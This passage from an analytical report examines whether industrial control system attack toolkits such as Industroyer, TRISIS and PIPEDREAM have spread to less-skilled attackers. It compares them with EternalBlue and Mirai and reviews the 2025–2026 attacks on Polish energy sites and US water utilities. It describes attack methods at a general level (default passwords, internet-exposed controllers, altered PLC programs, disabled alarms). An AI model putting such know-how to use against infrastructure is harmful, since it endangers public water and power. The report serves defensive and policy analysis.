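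If expertise is scarce, some groups should have reached industrial equipment and wanted to cause harm, but stopped because they did not know how. Lee wrote that a typical state "cyber team" is good with Windows, while the lower levels of a control network require engineering skills and knowledge of the particular system. He also suspected that attackers already had malware in many industrial networks but had not used it, because they were there to learn and prepare for a conflict. Those attackers would have lacked a motive to cause harm, so an easier tool would have made no difference.

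Counts of groups and malware can't show whether a lack of expertise or a lack of motive has kept industrial malware rare. Dragos knew of eleven groups targeting industrial systems in 2019, as Cary and Cebul report, yet Wylie could list only nine malicious programs able to affect industrial devices by 2025. A group's failed attempts, recruitment of engineers or internal messages would be more useful evidence.

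**Can experts put their knowledge into software?** A good test would be to give a finished toolkit to trained intruders with no industrial background, and compare what they can do to a test plant with what a similar group can do without it. Industroyer's module for substation equipment could identify breakers from standard labels, which is evidence that some of the expertise can go into software. The academic paper *ICSREF* (2018) extends this to some process knowledge. It introduces a program that automates the analysis of PLC software, which specialists had done slowly by hand, and can extract information about the physical system without prior knowledge of it. Green and colleagues had found a PLC's program extremely hard to interpret without the engineers' notes, so this could save an attacker considerable work, though the attacker would still have to decide what to do with the information.

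A later toolkit made the equipment easier to command. The US Department of Defense's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS SCADA* (2022) describes modular tools that run highly automated attacks on certain controllers and provide a console imitating the controller's command interface. An attacker using this console would not have to learn the protocol, but would still have to know which command produces the desired effect at the target plant.

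The best measure of how much expertise a toolkit transfers is how much work experts must do before the same code works at a second site. Most of the expertise has transferred if they only have to change some addresses, but little has if they have to write new modules and study the process again. Brodt (2023) writes in *A Brief History of ICS-Tailored Attacks* that attackers typically have to tailor their malware to the target. The work required also depends on the toolkit. *Industroyer2 and INCONTROLLER* describes a successor to Industroyer as highly targeted and another toolkit found in 2022 as much more reusable.

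Public tools have an advantage because their developers concentrate on widely used products. In FireEye's survey, 60 percent of the manufacturer-specific tools were for Siemens products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Public ICS Intrusion Tools "Lower the Bar" for Hackers*.

To show that other people can get and run a toolkit, investigators would have to find a copy for sale, a leak, or an attack by people who demonstrably had not written the toolkit they used. They would then have to establish whether the attackers achieved the result they wanted. Someone who causes an accidental stoppage with a borrowed toolkit has run it, but has not gained the expertise that analysts expected toolkits to provide.

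### Spread inside a group and spread to outsiders

Once a toolkit exists, its developers could hand the final stage of an attack to less-specialised colleagues, or people outside the group could get hold of the toolkit. Writers often treat these possibilities as one, although a toolkit could spread widely inside a state organisation without leaving it.

A toolkit spreads much more easily within a group, because its developers can configure it for the next target, test it on suitable equipment, fix errors and answer the operators' questions. The operators may know little about substations, but others in the organisation do. Slowik's phrase about network operators and his suggestion that a specialist team developed industrial tools for Sandworm both describe this situation.

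The group behind TRISIS also seems to have had outside help. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) concludes with high confidence that a research institute owned by the Russian government supported the intrusion, and that it most likely built custom intrusion tools for the attackers. This does not establish who wrote the code for the safety controller, but it does suggest that specialists in one organisation supplied operators elsewhere. Codified knowledge is especially useful in that arrangement.

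An outsider who obtained the same files would have none of this support. To use the Kyiv copies of Industroyer against another grid, they would have to get into its network, survey it, replace the settings and recognise the error in the relay tool. Those tasks require much of the expertise the toolkit was supposed to replace.

The two kinds of spread should also leave different evidence. A state group that has delegated the final stage should be able to attack more often, or attack more sites at once, without recruiting many more industrial specialists. Evidence of spread to outsiders would be an unrelated criminal or activist group using the same toolkit. More attacks by Sandworm would support the claim about delegation but would be almost no evidence of spread to outsiders.

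Ideas can also spread without the software. Slowik told Threatpost's readers that groups "simply observing" past attacks could learn what had worked and what had not. But building a new toolkit from published analyses takes capable developers, so the spread of ideas helps new experts more than less-skilled attackers.

### Which tools are commodities?

A commodity tool is one that people who did not build it can readily get and use. Kempinski and colleagues add that it must be intended to find or exploit weaknesses, whether a criminal or a professional tester uses it. They class engineers' ordinary configuration software separately because it has a benign purpose and often requires training. They count malware that its creators keep to themselves, such as Stuxnet and INCONTROLLER, as non-commodity.

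Many of the public exploit modules are commodities by this definition, but Industroyer and TRISIS are not, because their makers did not offer them to other users and neither was ready for use at another site. Wylie's definition of industrial malware separates the two groups differently, by requiring malicious intent and adverse effects.

*Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues, 2021) attributes a rise in threats to the "mushrooming" of commodity tools that help with the early or late stages of an attack. For the late stages, this is true of a public module that sends a command to a controller. It does not mean that anyone could get a complete toolkit like Industroyer, which supports several protocols, coordinates timing and can delay recovery.

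A tool can become a commodity later if somebody leaks it or publishes a usable version. It may also stay useful for a long time, because industrial sites replace equipment slowly. Kempinski and colleagues note that attackers in 2022 used tools researchers had published ten years earlier.

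## Did the toolkits spread to less-skilled attackers?

As of December 2026, investigators have not publicly documented any attack in which a group unrelated to the developers used Industroyer, TRISIS or a later industrial toolkit. The core of TRISIS has been freely available online since December 2017, so secrecy alone cannot explain this.

The table lists the industrial tools that researchers have reported since 2016. Wylie counts nine programs as industrial malware, and six of them are in the table (Industroyer, TRISIS, Industroyer2, PIPEDREAM, FrostyGoop and Fuxnet). The public list *awesome ics malware* adds several others, and Industrial Cyber Brief's *New Windows remote-access trojan uses AI and can send SCADA commands* (2026) describes the newest tool. Some of these additions cannot send commands to industrial equipment, and at least one has never worked.

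| Tool and date | Suspected developer | Known user | Earlier code reused | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industroyer, 2016 | Sandworm (Russian military intelligence) | Sandworm | Apparently a public programming toolkit, in one module | Blackout of about an hour in Kyiv |
| TRISIS, 2017 | Group tied to a Russian state research institute | The same group, perhaps with partners | None known | Several shutdowns at one Saudi plant |
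| COSMICENERGY, uploaded 2021, reported 2023 | Unknown, possibly a Russian contractor preparing exercises | None | Open-source protocol code | None |
| Industroyer2, 2022 | Sandworm | Sandworm | Industroyer | None, because defenders stopped the attack |
| PIPEDREAM (INCONTROLLER), 2022 | An unnamed state-backed group | None | None known | None, because researchers found it before any known use |
| IoT Exploit Tool, 2023 | Probably a security-testing team | None | Over 1,000 public exploits | None |
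| IOCONTROL, 2023–24 | BAUXITE, which overlaps with an Iranian group | BAUXITE | None known | Backdoor on more than 400 devices; some fuel systems went offline by accident |
| FrostyGoop, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | None established | Heating failed in hundreds of Ukrainian apartment buildings |
| Fuxnet, 2024 | BlackJack, a pro-Ukrainian group | BlackJack | None known | Damage to sensor equipment in Moscow, extent disputed |
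| Chaya_003, 2024 | Unknown | None known | None known | None known |
| DynoWiper, 2025 | Russian state group, identity disputed | The same group | Resembles Sandworm's wipers, but not closely enough to prove reuse | Destroyed files on operators' computers in Poland |
| ZionSiphon, 2025–26 | Unknown, with anti-Israeli messages | None known | Largely AI-generated | None, because it does not work |
| Neural Override, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | No named victims |

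Only Industroyer2 clearly descends from an earlier toolkit, and Sandworm made both.

In two of the attacks, the developer and the user may have been different. Nobody has publicly identified who made or used FrostyGoop. TRISIS may have involved several organisations. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* attributes the attack to people with ties to TsNIIKhM, the research institute that FireEye had linked to it. Slowik (2022), in *Zeroing in on XENOTIME*, warns that collaborating organisations and work centres make it misleading to speak of a single attacker. Even if TRISIS changed hands, it would have passed only between specialists working for one state.

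FrostyGoop comes closest to what analysts expected. It sent commands in Modbus, an old and openly documented industrial protocol. Wylie recounts that after Dragos published its analysis, people asked how FrostyGoop differed from the Modbus attack code that researchers had already written. So an attacker did not have to steal a state's toolkit to get this ability. Mandiant, the security company that reported COSMICENERGY, likewise found that its makers had taken the protocol code from open-source projects. The ability to communicate with equipment has therefore spread, mostly through open standards and shared code. The FrostyGoop attackers still had to get into a heating company and find its controllers, and Dragos traced the probable break-in to nine months before the heating failed.

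### Industroyer2 was less general than Industroyer

In April 2022, Sandworm used Industroyer2 to try to cut the power at a Ukrainian energy company, but Ukraine's computer emergency response team stopped the attack before it did any damage. Dark Reading's *6 Malware Tools Designed to Disrupt Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes Industroyer2 as fine-tuned to that company's systems. It used one of the original Industroyer's four protocols, and its settings were built into the program, so its makers had to rebuild it for each victim. ESET, which analysed both versions, doubted that this was a problem for Sandworm, since the group had used the malware only twice in more than five years.

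Industroyer2 was aimed at one Ukrainian company, so it was less useful to other attackers than a configurable tool would have been. The design suited Sandworm, whose programmers could change the settings themselves and didn't need software that a stranger could configure. A single file was also easier to deliver than a launcher with several modules.

Daniel Kapellmann Zafra of Mandiant told Dark Reading that industrial malware had become easier to use and more flexible. This is much truer of PIPEDREAM than of Industroyer2. According to Wylie, part of PIPEDREAM has a base program that communicates with the controllers and exchangeable parts that carry out the attacks, so a user could add an attack without dealing with the protocol again. PIPEDREAM also works against products from several manufacturers. It would probably be the most useful toolkit in the table to an outsider, but it has not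 become public. The only PIPEDREAM sample for which *awesome ics malware* gives an identifier is a supporting component with no industrial function.

### Nine years of public TRISIS code

On 22 December 2017, about a week after the first public reports on TRISIS, Schneider Electric uploaded a file called Library.zip to VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for checking. Three sources told CyberScoop that this was a mistake. The file contained the backbone of the malware. TechTarget's *Trisis ICS malware was publicly available after attack* notes that nobody could re-create TRISIS from that file alone, but other pieces were already public, and CyberScoop reported that the upload made the full set available. Schneider soon received a notice to remove the file, but other people had already copied it to GitHub and elsewhere. According to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's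 *ICS Summary for Week of January 26th*, VirusTotal later restored it for researchers.

Experts disagreed about the risk of further TRISIS attacks. Assante commented in a SANS Institute newsletter that the attackers had invested so much that it was "very likely that we will see this used again". Dragos wrote in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the malware was so closely targeted that it probably posed no immediate threat to Schneider's other customers. By June 2025, Wylie still knew of no deployment beyond the original attack. On public evidence, Dragos' forecast has held up better so far, since not even the original attackers are known to have used the malware again.

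The published code was useful to specialists with access to the equipment. A team from the security company Nozomi Networks and the researcher Marina Krotofil spent a year studying and re-creating TRISIS. They then demonstrated how it could be used in a destructive attack and gave away tools for detecting it, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Release Free TRITON/TRISIS Malware Detection Tools*. Dragos' analysts also crashed a Triconex controller by running TRISIS against it in a laboratory.

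Security Affairs' *Russian Government-owned research institute linked to Triton attacks* reports that FireEye believed the makers of TRISIS had needed hardware and software that are not widely available. They also had to work out a protocol that Schneider had never published. The leak spared later users that work but didn't give them a safety controller to practise on.

The coding error that ended the Saudi operation is a poor explanation for the lack of reuse. Wylie points out that the simpler parts of TRISIS could stop a plant without the sophisticated part that modified the controller's own software. An attacker who only wanted a shutdown could have reused those simpler parts, but would have needed a victim with the right Triconex product and access to the computer engineers use to program it. By then, the attacker would have had easier ways to stop the plant.

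The release of TRISIS is the best available test of whether publishing a toolkit is enough to spread it, but it is a single case, and the tool was unusually hard to reuse. The result might have been different if someone had leaked a working copy of PIPEDREAM.

### Attackers who could build a toolkit and did without one

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson. In August 2026 the team disclosed another target, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

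CERT Polska attributes the campaign to a group that others call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, while ESET and Dragos attribute it with moderate confidence to Sandworm (The Hacker News, 2026). Either way, the attackers belonged to a group with experience of industrial malware, since Sandworm made Industroyer and Berserk Bear was behind Havex.

At the farms, the attackers relied largely on default passwords. They logged in to the devices that connect each farm to the grid operator and used the devices' own functions to load corrupted firmware, delete files or reset settings. They had automated at least some of this. CERT Polska saw the destruction go through the devices on each network in numerical order and stop if one attempt failed. The grid operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity.

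The attack on the smaller plant had a greater physical effect and needed more preparation. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers spent a week exploring the plant's network. They then stopped several programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and set passwords to keep the staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded saved programs, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. The attackers also tried and failed to reach some of the plant's motor drives, most likely because they had not studied the drives thoroughly.

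Neither report describes an industrial toolkit. The evidence is incomplete because the attackers wiped several devices and the plant's staff reset the controllers, which deleted their logs. Still, ordinary access and the equipment's own functions seem to have been enough for the attackers.

The attackers in Poland could strike 30 sites on the same day largely because the sites resembled each other. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* points to their standardised configurations, and adds that attackers would need deeper knowledge of particular sites, or similar access to many more of them, to have a greater effect on operations. The victims' uniform equipment and passwords did much to make the attack repeatable, whereas analysts had expected toolkits to do this.

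Sandworm had already moved away from specialised malware in Ukraine. Mandiant reported in 2023 that, six months after the failed Industroyer2 attack, the group caused a blackout by misusing control software already installed at a substation. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) says the Iranian-linked group CyberAv3ngers probably used standard engineering software rather than custom malware against water utilities. The SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says that new malware families did not define 2025, and that many of the most disruptive incidents never involved a controller because attackers disabled the ordinary computers that operators depend on.

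These cases suggest that a toolkit may not be the default way to carry out the last stage of an attack. If groups that can build toolkits often find it easier to work without them, less-skilled attackers have less reason to look for them.

### The tools that did spread

Some attack tools for information technology (IT) spread to other attackers, as analysts had expected industrial toolkits to do. Security researchers widely attribute EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, to the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within a month, attackers had built it into WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Sandworm used the same exploit in NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies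 around the world. Criminals later used EternalBlue to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

Two rival states and many criminals were using the tool within months, though one state had built it at great expense. WannaCry also stopped production at Renault factories, although none of its code was specific to car manufacturing.

Mirai spread to even less-skilled attackers. It took over cameras, routers and similar devices by trying a short list of factory passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. One of its creators published the code in the autumn of 2016, and other people soon ran their own versions. An employee of a Liberian telephone company paid a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, to attack a competitor, and Kaye did so with a modified version of Mirai. Nobody has documented a hacker adapting someone else's industrial toolkit and making money from it in this way.

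In 2015 somebody leaked the builder for ZeusVM, a program that steals online banking details. A builder produces a ready-to-use copy of the malware, so its user does not have to write one. Schick (2015) describes the worry that criminals would use the leaked builder to make their own variants.

Metasploit and Cobalt Strike spread like ordinary software. Metasploit is a free collection of exploits that began in 2003. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for controlling compromised computers, and criminals use pirated copies. Both have documentation, training courses and many experienced users who can answer questions. Skilled attackers use them too. FireEye's report on the origins of TRISIS describes a person linked to the TRISIS group who had been testing customised versions of both since at least 2013.

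Generic malware reaches industrial computers without anyone targeting them. Kaspersky's products blocked malicious files or links on 19.17 percent of the industrial computers they protected in the third quarter of 2026, according to IntelFusions' *Backdoor surge pushes East Asia up industrial malware ranks* (2026). A sharp rise in East Asia came mostly from XRed, a backdoor that spreads through infected files, so it can reach a power plant without the attacker understanding how one works. The version involved dates from 2024, and users apparently set off the surge by opening files that had been on their computers for some time.

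### Conditions for diffusion

A tool is more likely to spread if its targets are uniform. EternalBlue worked on Windows computers everywhere, and Mirai on any device with one of the passwords on its list. TRISIS, by contrast, needed one type of processor board and contained fixed addresses from the controller's internal software.

IOCONTROL supports this point, since it contains the least industrial knowledge of the tools in the table but reached the most industrial devices. BAUXITE put it on more than 400 devices from several manufacturers, far more than TRISIS or Industroyer are known to have reached. This was possible because the devices ran Linux, a common operating system. Wylie excludes IOCONTROL from his list of industrial malware because it contains general knowledge of Linux and none of industrial equipment.

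The amount of work a tool requires at each new site is a separate factor. Two plants may have identical controllers but use them for different purposes. Someone using Industroyer had to know which switch numbers belonged to which equipment, whereas a Mirai user did not have to know what a camera was filming. An attacker targeting many sites has to repeat this work at each one, unless they accept a crude effect such as breaking every device they can reach, as in Poland.

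To spread to less-skilled attackers, a toolkit has to be available as well as reusable, and no known state-built toolkit for industrial attacks has been both. TRISIS is available but hardly reusable, and PIPEDREAM, which seems fairly reusable, isn't available. A public collection such as IoT Exploit Tool, with about 175 exploits for industrial products, comes closer to being both. However, the copy Dragos found needed a key to run, and Dragos had no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

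A fourth condition is quick feedback. Someone who runs Mirai sees within minutes whether new devices are joining, and can easily change the code and try again. The attackers who used TRISIS learned of their error when the plant stopped and its owner began investigating. Without similar equipment to practise on, a beginner gets few attempts, and each one may reveal the intrusion. This also limits how much tacit knowledge they can gain from a borrowed tool.

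Finally, profit gives people a reason to maintain a tool, sell it and help its users. Criminals can earn money from stolen bank details, ransom payments and attacks for hire. They can also extort a factory by encrypting its office computers, without touching a safety controller. There is a small market for access to industrial systems, though selling access is different from selling a toolkit that can use it. Forescout, for example, found the activist group TwoNet advertising access to control systems in Poland.

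These conditions come from comparing tools after it was known whether they had spread, so they could fit the past better than they predict the future. They also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to say which matters most. For example, uniform targets reduce the work at each site, make testing easier, and make a tool more profitable because it works at many sites. Still, the comparison suggests that availability alone is not enough for a tool to spread. The conditions can also change as industries do. The energy industry is installing thousands of similar solar and wind sites, which makes its equipment a more uniform target.

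### Was it tacit knowledge, organisation or motive?

Before TRISIS existed, scholars of cyber conflict had already questioned the idea that attack tools favour the weak. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argued that Stuxnet had required intelligence, engineering and testing that few states could provide, and that it only delayed Iran's programme temporarily. The record since then fits his argument, because the most capable toolkits in the table appear to come from states. But Lindsay was mainly explaining why such an attack is difficult to develop. The argument that toolkits help less-skilled attackers assumes that somebody else does that work once and later users don't have to repeat it. TRISIS is a more direct test of that assumption, because it had already been developed and its code was freely available.

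Rebecca Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the cost of an attack depends on how well each side's organisations manage complex technology. She estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. On this account, a toolkit is more useful to an organisation that can test, correct and adapt it, as Sandworm did when it turned Industroyer into Industroyer2.

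Max Smeets reaches a similar conclusion in *No Shortcuts* (2022), which explains why many states have struggled to build a military cyber force. He divides what they need into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and regards people as the most important. A leak can provide exploits and tools, but the recipient still has to find the rest.

Tacit knowledge and organisation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because EternalBlue and Mirai were useful to people who had neither the developers' experience nor a large organisation. Those users needed little tacit knowledge because their targets were uniform and any disruption was enough, whereas an attack on a specific plant requires far more of it.

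Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) helps explain this difference. Drawing on Russian operations against Ukraine, including the two blackouts, Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so an attacker who improves one usually loses some of the others. The Polish attacks look consistent with this, since the attackers hit many farms at once but did not interrupt generation. NotPetya spread quickly and did enormous damage, but it reached far beyond its apparent target. A toolkit may speed up some steps without removing the trade-off. A less-skilled attacker who doesn't care about control can avoid part of the problem, but such an attacker has little need for an industrial toolkit.

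Other attackers may also have lacked a motive. Criminals may have ignored TRISIS because they saw no money in it, and rival states may have ignored it because they had their own tools. A failed attempt by someone who did want to attack would point to a lack of skill instead.

ZionSiphon may be such a case. The program contains political messages and names parts of Israel's water sector, according to CyberScoop, and was apparently meant to raise chlorine levels. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that it has circulated since 2025 and that an error in its location check prevents it from activating. Repairing that error would not be enough, because the program looks for files and processes that do not exist at real plants, according to Dragos' *ZionSiphon*. Dragos estimates that its author would need months of research and probably an intrusion at the intended victim to make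 it work. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* adds that a pump designed to deliver a small amount of chlorine physically cannot suddenly deliver hundreds of times as much.

ZionSiphon's author evidently lacked process knowledge but wanted at least to appear dangerous. The DomainTools report's title raises the possibility that ZionSiphon was propaganda, which would make it weaker evidence about skill. But Dragos writes that its analysts regularly find industrial attack tools in malware collections and that many do not work. Some of these are probably research or testing tools. The rest suggest that a number of people have tried to build such tools and failed, which supports the explanation that attackers lacked the necessary knowledge.

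Attackers have also divided the work between groups. The SANS Institute describes a group called SYLVANITE that breaks into networks and passes the access to others. This saves a team able to attack industrial systems from having to break in itself, but it doesn't help intruders who have no such team.

### Could the spread have gone unnoticed?

Investigators miss some cases, and if they missed most of them, the absence of known cases would mean little. Fewer than 10 percent of operational technology (OT) networks have monitoring, according to Dragos figures in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. In 2025, 30 percent of the firm's investigations began because someone suspected that something was wrong, and in most of those cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Dragos has a commercial interest in saying this, but the Polish case supports it. Contractors were working at the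 smaller plant on the day of the attack, and CERT Polska says the company first blamed their engineers. The team investigated only because it knew of the other attacks.

Sabotage can also remain unknown for many years. Researchers publicly analysed fast16 only in 2026, although *awesome ics malware* dates it to 2005, five years before Stuxnet became public. Fast16 altered the results of engineering simulations instead of interfering with controllers, so its victims would have seen wrong numbers but no stoppage.

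The experts who built Fast16 wanted to stay hidden. Less-skilled attackers are less able to hide, and activists usually want publicity. If an activist had used TRISIS successfully, there is a good chance they would have announced it. A failed attempt is easier to miss, because a plant might record it as an unexplained fault. The known record is therefore better evidence that outsiders have not used these toolkits successfully than that they have not tried and failed.

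A capable group may also be keeping a tool in reserve. CISA's *HatMan*, the US government's analysis of TRISIS, said there was no reason to assume that the errors remained unfixed or that no unseen working copy existed. PIPEDREAM shows that a state-backed group can finish a dangerous toolkit well before using it. A quiet period is therefore not proof that states lack the ability. The possibility of hidden tools is a weaker reason to think that less-skilled attackers have it, because a tool that its makers are holding back for a conflict has not reached anyone else.

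## How have less-skilled attackers reached industrial equipment without such toolkits?

Less-skilled attackers have reached industrial equipment mainly because its owners connected it to the internet. An attacker can then skip the office network and, if the device still has its factory password, log in and use the functions meant for engineers and operators.

Mandiant described this pattern in its 2021 study *Crimes of Opportunity*. Intruders with little industrial experience were using common tools to enter exposed systems, such as solar panels and building controls, and posting screenshots as proof. Some misunderstood what they had found. One boasted of a rail control system that turned out to run model trains, and a group presented an Israeli restaurant's kitchen ventilation as a gas system. Mandiant still took the intrusions seriously, partly because each gave the intruders a chance to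 learn.

In November 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, the Iranian-linked group CyberAv3ngers broke into a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The group made the facility's equipment, some of which contained Israeli components, display anti-Israel messages, as McLaughlin (2026) recounts in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The attack caused no major disruption. It was part of a wider campaign that compromised at least 75 devices, according to FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers also replaced the working programs on such devices with their own.

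Two months later, Russian activists caused an overflow at a water facility in Texas, though customers kept their service. techyes' *Cyberattack drinking water epa inspection enforcement alert*, a news page that relays CyberScoop's reporting, says the activists were probably linked to Sandworm, the group behind Industroyer. If so, people linked to the makers of the best-known industrial toolkit affected a physical process, and there is no sign that they used the toolkit.

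### The 2026 campaign against US water utilities

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By March, attackers were disrupting programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at American water utilities, energy companies and local governments. According to the FBI and CISA, the attackers rented servers, ran the manufacturers' own programming software on them and connected to controllers that were open to the internet. They copied the project files, which contain a controller's program, then altered or deleted parts of the program and falsified what operators saw on their screens. In a few cases, victims lost money and had their operations disrupted.

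In one of these attacks, the attackers had to do more than log in. They loaded a program that still did the controller's normal work but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Someone had to read the original program closely enough to find those instructions. The FBI and CISA also found changes that disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could have become unsafe without the operators knowing. The agencies do not describe any resulting physical harm.

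The attacks in July were simpler and more numerous. On 26 and 27 July, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in other states soon reported similar incidents. After reaching a controller, the attackers changed its network address and password so that the utility could no longer monitor or command it remotely (FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). On some controllers they had to turn on password protection first, which suggests that those controllers previously had no password.

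*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers connected directly to cellular modems, with no firewall or gateway in between. Some utilities may not have known about the connection, because suppliers and contractors had installed modems that might be missing from the utilities' records, as CISA (2026) warned. The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside firms had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers reuse a successful method on other customers of the same firm. The attackers of the Polish wind and solar farms had the same advantage, because those farms were standardised.

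Attacks with the same method had quite different results:

- In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the pump at the treatment plant stopped. The town used water from a storage tank and asked residents to save water. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours.
- In Clayton County, Georgia, attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station, and water pressure fell in parts of the county. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, so the authority told customers to boil their water. It restored service within hours and lifted the notice after tests.
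- In New Jersey, two utilities temporarily lost remote control. Their staff operated the equipment by hand and customers had uninterrupted service, a state spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive.
- In Rapid City, South Dakota, the incident affected a specialised pump in the wastewater system, according to SAN's *12 states, 100 towns*.

FBI and EPA also received reports of flooding, but they do not say where it happened or whether it damaged anything.

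Sources measure the size of the campaign differently. By early August, utilities in at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota, figures reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). CISA later said that over 100 exposed water and wastewater systems were hit in July. The New York Times found signs of malicious activity in at least 100 municipalities, but some of those cases may have been unrelated to the campaign.

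Robert Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin he could not recall so many targets "at once with operational impact". Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official who now works for a security company, told PBS News Hour that the attackers had taken disruptive actions in only a very small number of cases. Both can be right, because industrial attacks with any physical effect had been so rare that even a small share of these victims was a large number by comparison.

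### A British power plant shuts down

Also in July, a cyberattack shut down a British power plant for four days. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that the shutdown had no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply.

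Nobody has published how the attackers got in or what they did. They may have used an exposed controller, encrypted the office computers or carried out a carefully prepared attack on the turbines. The four days are also hard to interpret. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz that four days could be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. The case shows that a small plant can lose several days of production to a cyberattack, but it doesn't yet show how much skill that takes.

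### How firm is the attribution?

The table places each event on the scale from nuisance to physical damage.

| Event | Place on the scale | Who is blamed, and how firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa and related attacks, from November 2023 | Mostly nuisance, with some disruption | CyberAv3ngers, which the US government officially ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard |
| Texas overflow, January 2024 | Nuisance, since service continued | Russian activists, with a probable link to Sandworm |
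| US controllers, spring 2026 | Disruption in a few cases, with safeguards against damage disabled | An Iranian-affiliated group, in an official US assessment |
| Minnesota, July 2026 | Nuisance in most towns, disruption in Braham | Iran, in preliminary and unofficial assessments |
| Clayton County, July 2026 | Disruption | Iran is suspected, as part of the same campaign |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Disruption | Iran, according to a newspaper's unnamed sources |

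The seven US agencies that signed the assessment of the spring attacks said they had previously reported similar activity by CyberAv3ngers, but they did not say that the group was responsible for these attacks.

The evidence that Iran carried out the July attacks is weaker. US intelligence officials called Iran the likely culprit but had not reached a definitive conclusion by early August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The FBI and EPA did not name a culprit. An unnamed expert told McLaughlin of intelligence linking the activity to the Revolutionary Guard, but the government had not officially attributed the attacks as of 12 August and does not appear to have done so publicly since.

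Politics may partly explain the lack of an official attribution. According to Schneier (2026) in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, President Trump rejected the Iranian explanation and blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" state government. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* suggests that he may have wanted to protect negotiations with Iran. If so, we could infer little about the strength of the evidence from the lack of an official attribution.

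A claim of responsibility doesn't settle the matter either. According to Check Point Research, a group called APT Iran said in August that it had attacked Minnesota together with CyberAv3ngers. The FBI and CISA list "APT Iran" as another name for CyberAv3ngers, so it is unclear whether there were two groups. Such groups also gain from publicity, and CSIS observes that Iranian actors publicise attacks and invent or exaggerate their effects.

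The Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* reports that the security firm Tenable found the pattern of the Minnesota attacks consistent with CyberAv3ngers but avoided blaming anyone. The similarity is weak evidence because the method is so simple. The July attackers also targeted different models of controller from those the agencies had listed in the spring, and mostly made cruder changes. Minnesota officials said it was unclear whether a single actor had carried out all the attacks. Iran or people working for it seem most likely to be behind the July campaign, given the war, the earlier attacks and the intelligence reports, but others could have copied the method.

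For the British plant, the link to Iran comes from The Telegraph's sources. The minister's statement confirms the incident but not who caused it.

### Do attackers with state backing count as less-skilled?

Junior members of a state group can be less skilled, but CyberAv3ngers as a group seems more capable. Its members wrote replacement programs for controllers in 2023, and the FBI and CISA also say it is the same group as BAUXITE, which used IOCONTROL. If it was behind the July attacks, it chose a much simpler method than it was capable of. CSIS plausibly suggests that in a war, quick attacks on poorly defended targets are more useful than tailored ones that take years to develop. CSIS also thinks that middle-ranking operators may have acted without orders from Iran's leaders, whose communications the war had damaged.

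The skill barrier is better judged by what an attack required than by who carried it out. The July attackers had to find exposed controllers, log in and change a few settings. The intruders in Mandiant's study had shown years before that people without state backing could do this. The July campaign is therefore good evidence that disrupting a small utility takes little skill, but weaker evidence that less-skilled people did so in this case. State backing may have given the attackers a motive, paid working time and rented servers.

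In late July, Micro-Comm, a small Kansas company that makes controllers for water utilities, discovered that attackers had breached its systems. Barracuda, a ransomware group that says it works for profit, claimed responsibility and published what it said were nearly 850,000 company files. The breach was apparently unrelated to the Iranian campaign, according to *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The file list refers to specific customers and to product diagrams, which could help somebody plan an attack on a water plant, but there is no sign that Barracuda tried to do this.

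### What limited the harm?

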